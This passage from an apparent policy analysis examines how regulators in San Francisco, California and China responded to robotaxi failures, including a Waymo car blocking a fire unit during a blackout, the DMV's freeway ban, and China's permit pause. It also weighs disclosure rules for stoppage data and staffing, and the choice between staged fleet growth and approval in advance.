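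The difference matters most for cars that cannot move. SFMTA reports that during the blackout, the city sent companies a message at 5:32 PM to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue, and repeated it five minutes later. A Waymo still blocked a fire unit, and at 5:53 PM a dispatcher was on hold trying to get it removed. In such a case, a company could meet the two-minute deadline without helping the firefighters. The rules should also require companies to report how long the last car took to leave.

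### The freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones. The order covers testing and passenger service but leaves city streets open to the cars, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. CBS News reports that Waymo planned to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, and the service was still suspended in late November, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

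The DMV can impose such a restriction at once if it finds an "imminent hazard," which its rules define as a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured, or that a severe injury will get worse, if it waits to finish investigating. The definition concerns future harm, so it could be met even though, as Waymo pointed out, the recent incidents on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. If ten more cars entered construction zones during an investigation, the chance of at least one serious injury to a worker would be about 10% if each car had a 1% chance of causing one, and about 1% if each had a 0.1% chance. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the risk per car, but the people at risk were on foot and had not agreed to take part, so the order seems reasonable.

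Waymo's own operating limits may already have failed. Infobae reports that three cars entered coned-off lanes on November 9, three days after Waymo changed them to keep cars away from closures. However, the DMV's spokesperson dated the incident with three cars to November 5, which would be before the change. The DMV did say that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction.

The company could ask within five days for a hearing, and the DMV would have to hold it within 21 days of the request, but the ban would stay in force meanwhile. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must submit data showing that it has corrected the problem. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. It has not published a pass mark. If it did, Waymo would know what to aim for and outsiders could check whether it got there.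 One possible pass mark is handling about 3,000 varied closures in a row without a mistake, which would suggest an error rate below one in 1,000.

The DMV could let Waymo return to freeways in steps, first with a specialist at the wheel, then without one on a few freeways. It has required a safety driver before. After software errors shut off the driving system in one of Pony.ai's cars and the car hit a barrier, the department eventually reinstated the company's permit on that condition, according to a background paper from the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

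### China's pause

China responded much more broadly to the Wuhan outage. In April 2026 it stopped issuing new permits to the whole industry, so companies could not add driverless cars to their fleets, start trials or enter new cities, according to Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026). Three government bodies, including the industry ministry, told cities with robotaxis to carry out a full review and supervise them more closely.

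The review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen (The Straits Times, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze*, 2026). In October, Xpeng received a license to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou as a "demonstration," which is generally the last major test before full commercial approval (China Economic Review, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*, 2026).

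An industry-wide pause makes sense while nobody knows the cause of an outage, because other companies' cars might have the same weakness. But it also holds back companies that have done nothing wrong, as when Pony.ai and WeRide had to wait because Baidu's cars had stopped. This delay would be easier to justify if the review had produced public lessons. When permits resumed, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, so outsiders still cannot tell whether the review made another such outage less likely.

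California restricted one company on one type of road without limiting its fleet size, while China restricted the growth of every fleet. California's approach suits a fault in how one company's cars drive. Restricting growth makes sense when a fault gets worse as more cars are added, although limiting only the affected company would often be enough.

### What should companies disclose?

San Francisco wants companies to disclose the number, duration and location of their cars' stops. Waymo voluntarily reported 1,593 stoppage events during the blackout but continued to claim that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports are confidential. The city therefore doesn't know how long those stops lasted, or how many were near a fire station or a bus line.

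The city's records are a poor substitute. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked transit vehicles, one of which was delayed for 41 minutes. The agency considers this a serious undercount because its staff were busy keeping the buses running.

Waymo objects that the count includes cars waiting in ordinary traffic. The objection has some merit, but it is a reason to publish more detail. The DMV's narrower measure, vehicle immobilization, counts a stop only if it happens in an active lane and ends with someone retrieving the car or driving it, in person or remotely. At most about 64 of the blackout's 1,593 stops would qualify. The measure would exclude a car that blocked a lane for 40 minutes and then drove off after advice from an assistant.

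Minutes stopped in a traffic lane would be a better main measure than the number of stops, with the longest stops listed separately. Suppose one fleet has 100 stops of 3 minutes each and another has 20 stops of 30 minutes each. The first fleet has five times as many stops, but the second blocks the road for twice as long, 600 minutes against 300. The company could mark stops that ordinary congestion caused, and auditors could check a sample.

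Staffing figures are also in dispute. A marked-up draft of California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* includes wording about response times and the number and location of personnel who deal with stranded cars. The adopted passage requires only a description of their roles and responsibilities. A staffing ratio would be simple to publish but could mislead, since a company that gets few requests for help per car needs fewer staff. The wait times for the slowest 1% of requests, on the busiest day of each quarter, would show more directly whether a company has enough staff.

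Companies have some justification for keeping detailed locations secret. Competitors could use them to learn where a company's business is concentrated, and a prankster could learn which streets are easiest to jam. Publishing monthly totals by neighborhood would avoid most of this risk, and city emergency planners could receive exact locations in confidence. SFMTA fears a long fight over confidentiality and wants the commission to decide in advance which data are public. It points out that ride-hailing companies have litigated similar claims for more than a decade.

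### Growing in stages or getting approval first

With staged growth, a company starts with a few cars on easier roads and expands if they do well. Its great advantage is that it uses evidence from real streets, where people do things that no engineer or official expected. An application written before July 2023 probably would not have mentioned coning. A small fleet also does less damage if something goes wrong.

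Waymo relies on similar reasoning. It told the commission that a requirement meant to give new companies road experience should not apply each time an established operator expands. That argument is fair for adding a few similar neighborhoods, but less convincing for freeways, where years of city driving did not prepare the cars for lane closures.

Stages are also bad at revealing failures that depend on fleet size or on rare events. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages with a smaller fleet. If a city has a major blackout once every three years on average, a six-month stage has only about a 15% chance of including one, so most companies would pass that stage without learning whether they could cope with one.

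Approval in advance can deal with such events, because a regulator can demand a plan and a drill before anyone gets hurt. It also gives cities some leverage. SFMTA says companies collaborate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending. However, the regulator depends heavily on what the company tells it, and an approval can soon be out of date. California's deployment permits have no expiration date, but the software may change every few weeks.

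Delaying a fleet's growth can also lead to more injuries. Waymo plans to add about 16,000 cars, which at its current mileage per car would drive 16 million miles a week. By the company's figures, they would have about 49 fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers over the same distance. If only half of those miles replace human driving because the cars are often empty, the benefit falls to about 19 a week, since the cars can also crash while empty. Holding all 16,000 back for four weeks would then mean about 75 more injury crashes. The benefit would be much smaller under a less favorable benchmark, but a regulator should still take into account the injuries that delay could cause.

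Combining the two approaches would avoid most of that delay. SFMTA asks for emergency plans that companies update as their fleets grow, discuss with local agencies and test in joint exercises. The DMV could require a company to pass a blackout drill before it doubles its fleet in a city, with the city's dispatchers calling the hotline. Each drill would be run at the doubled size, so small companies would have smaller drills. A company could run the drill while it was still building the cars, so the requirement would hold up growth only if the company failed.
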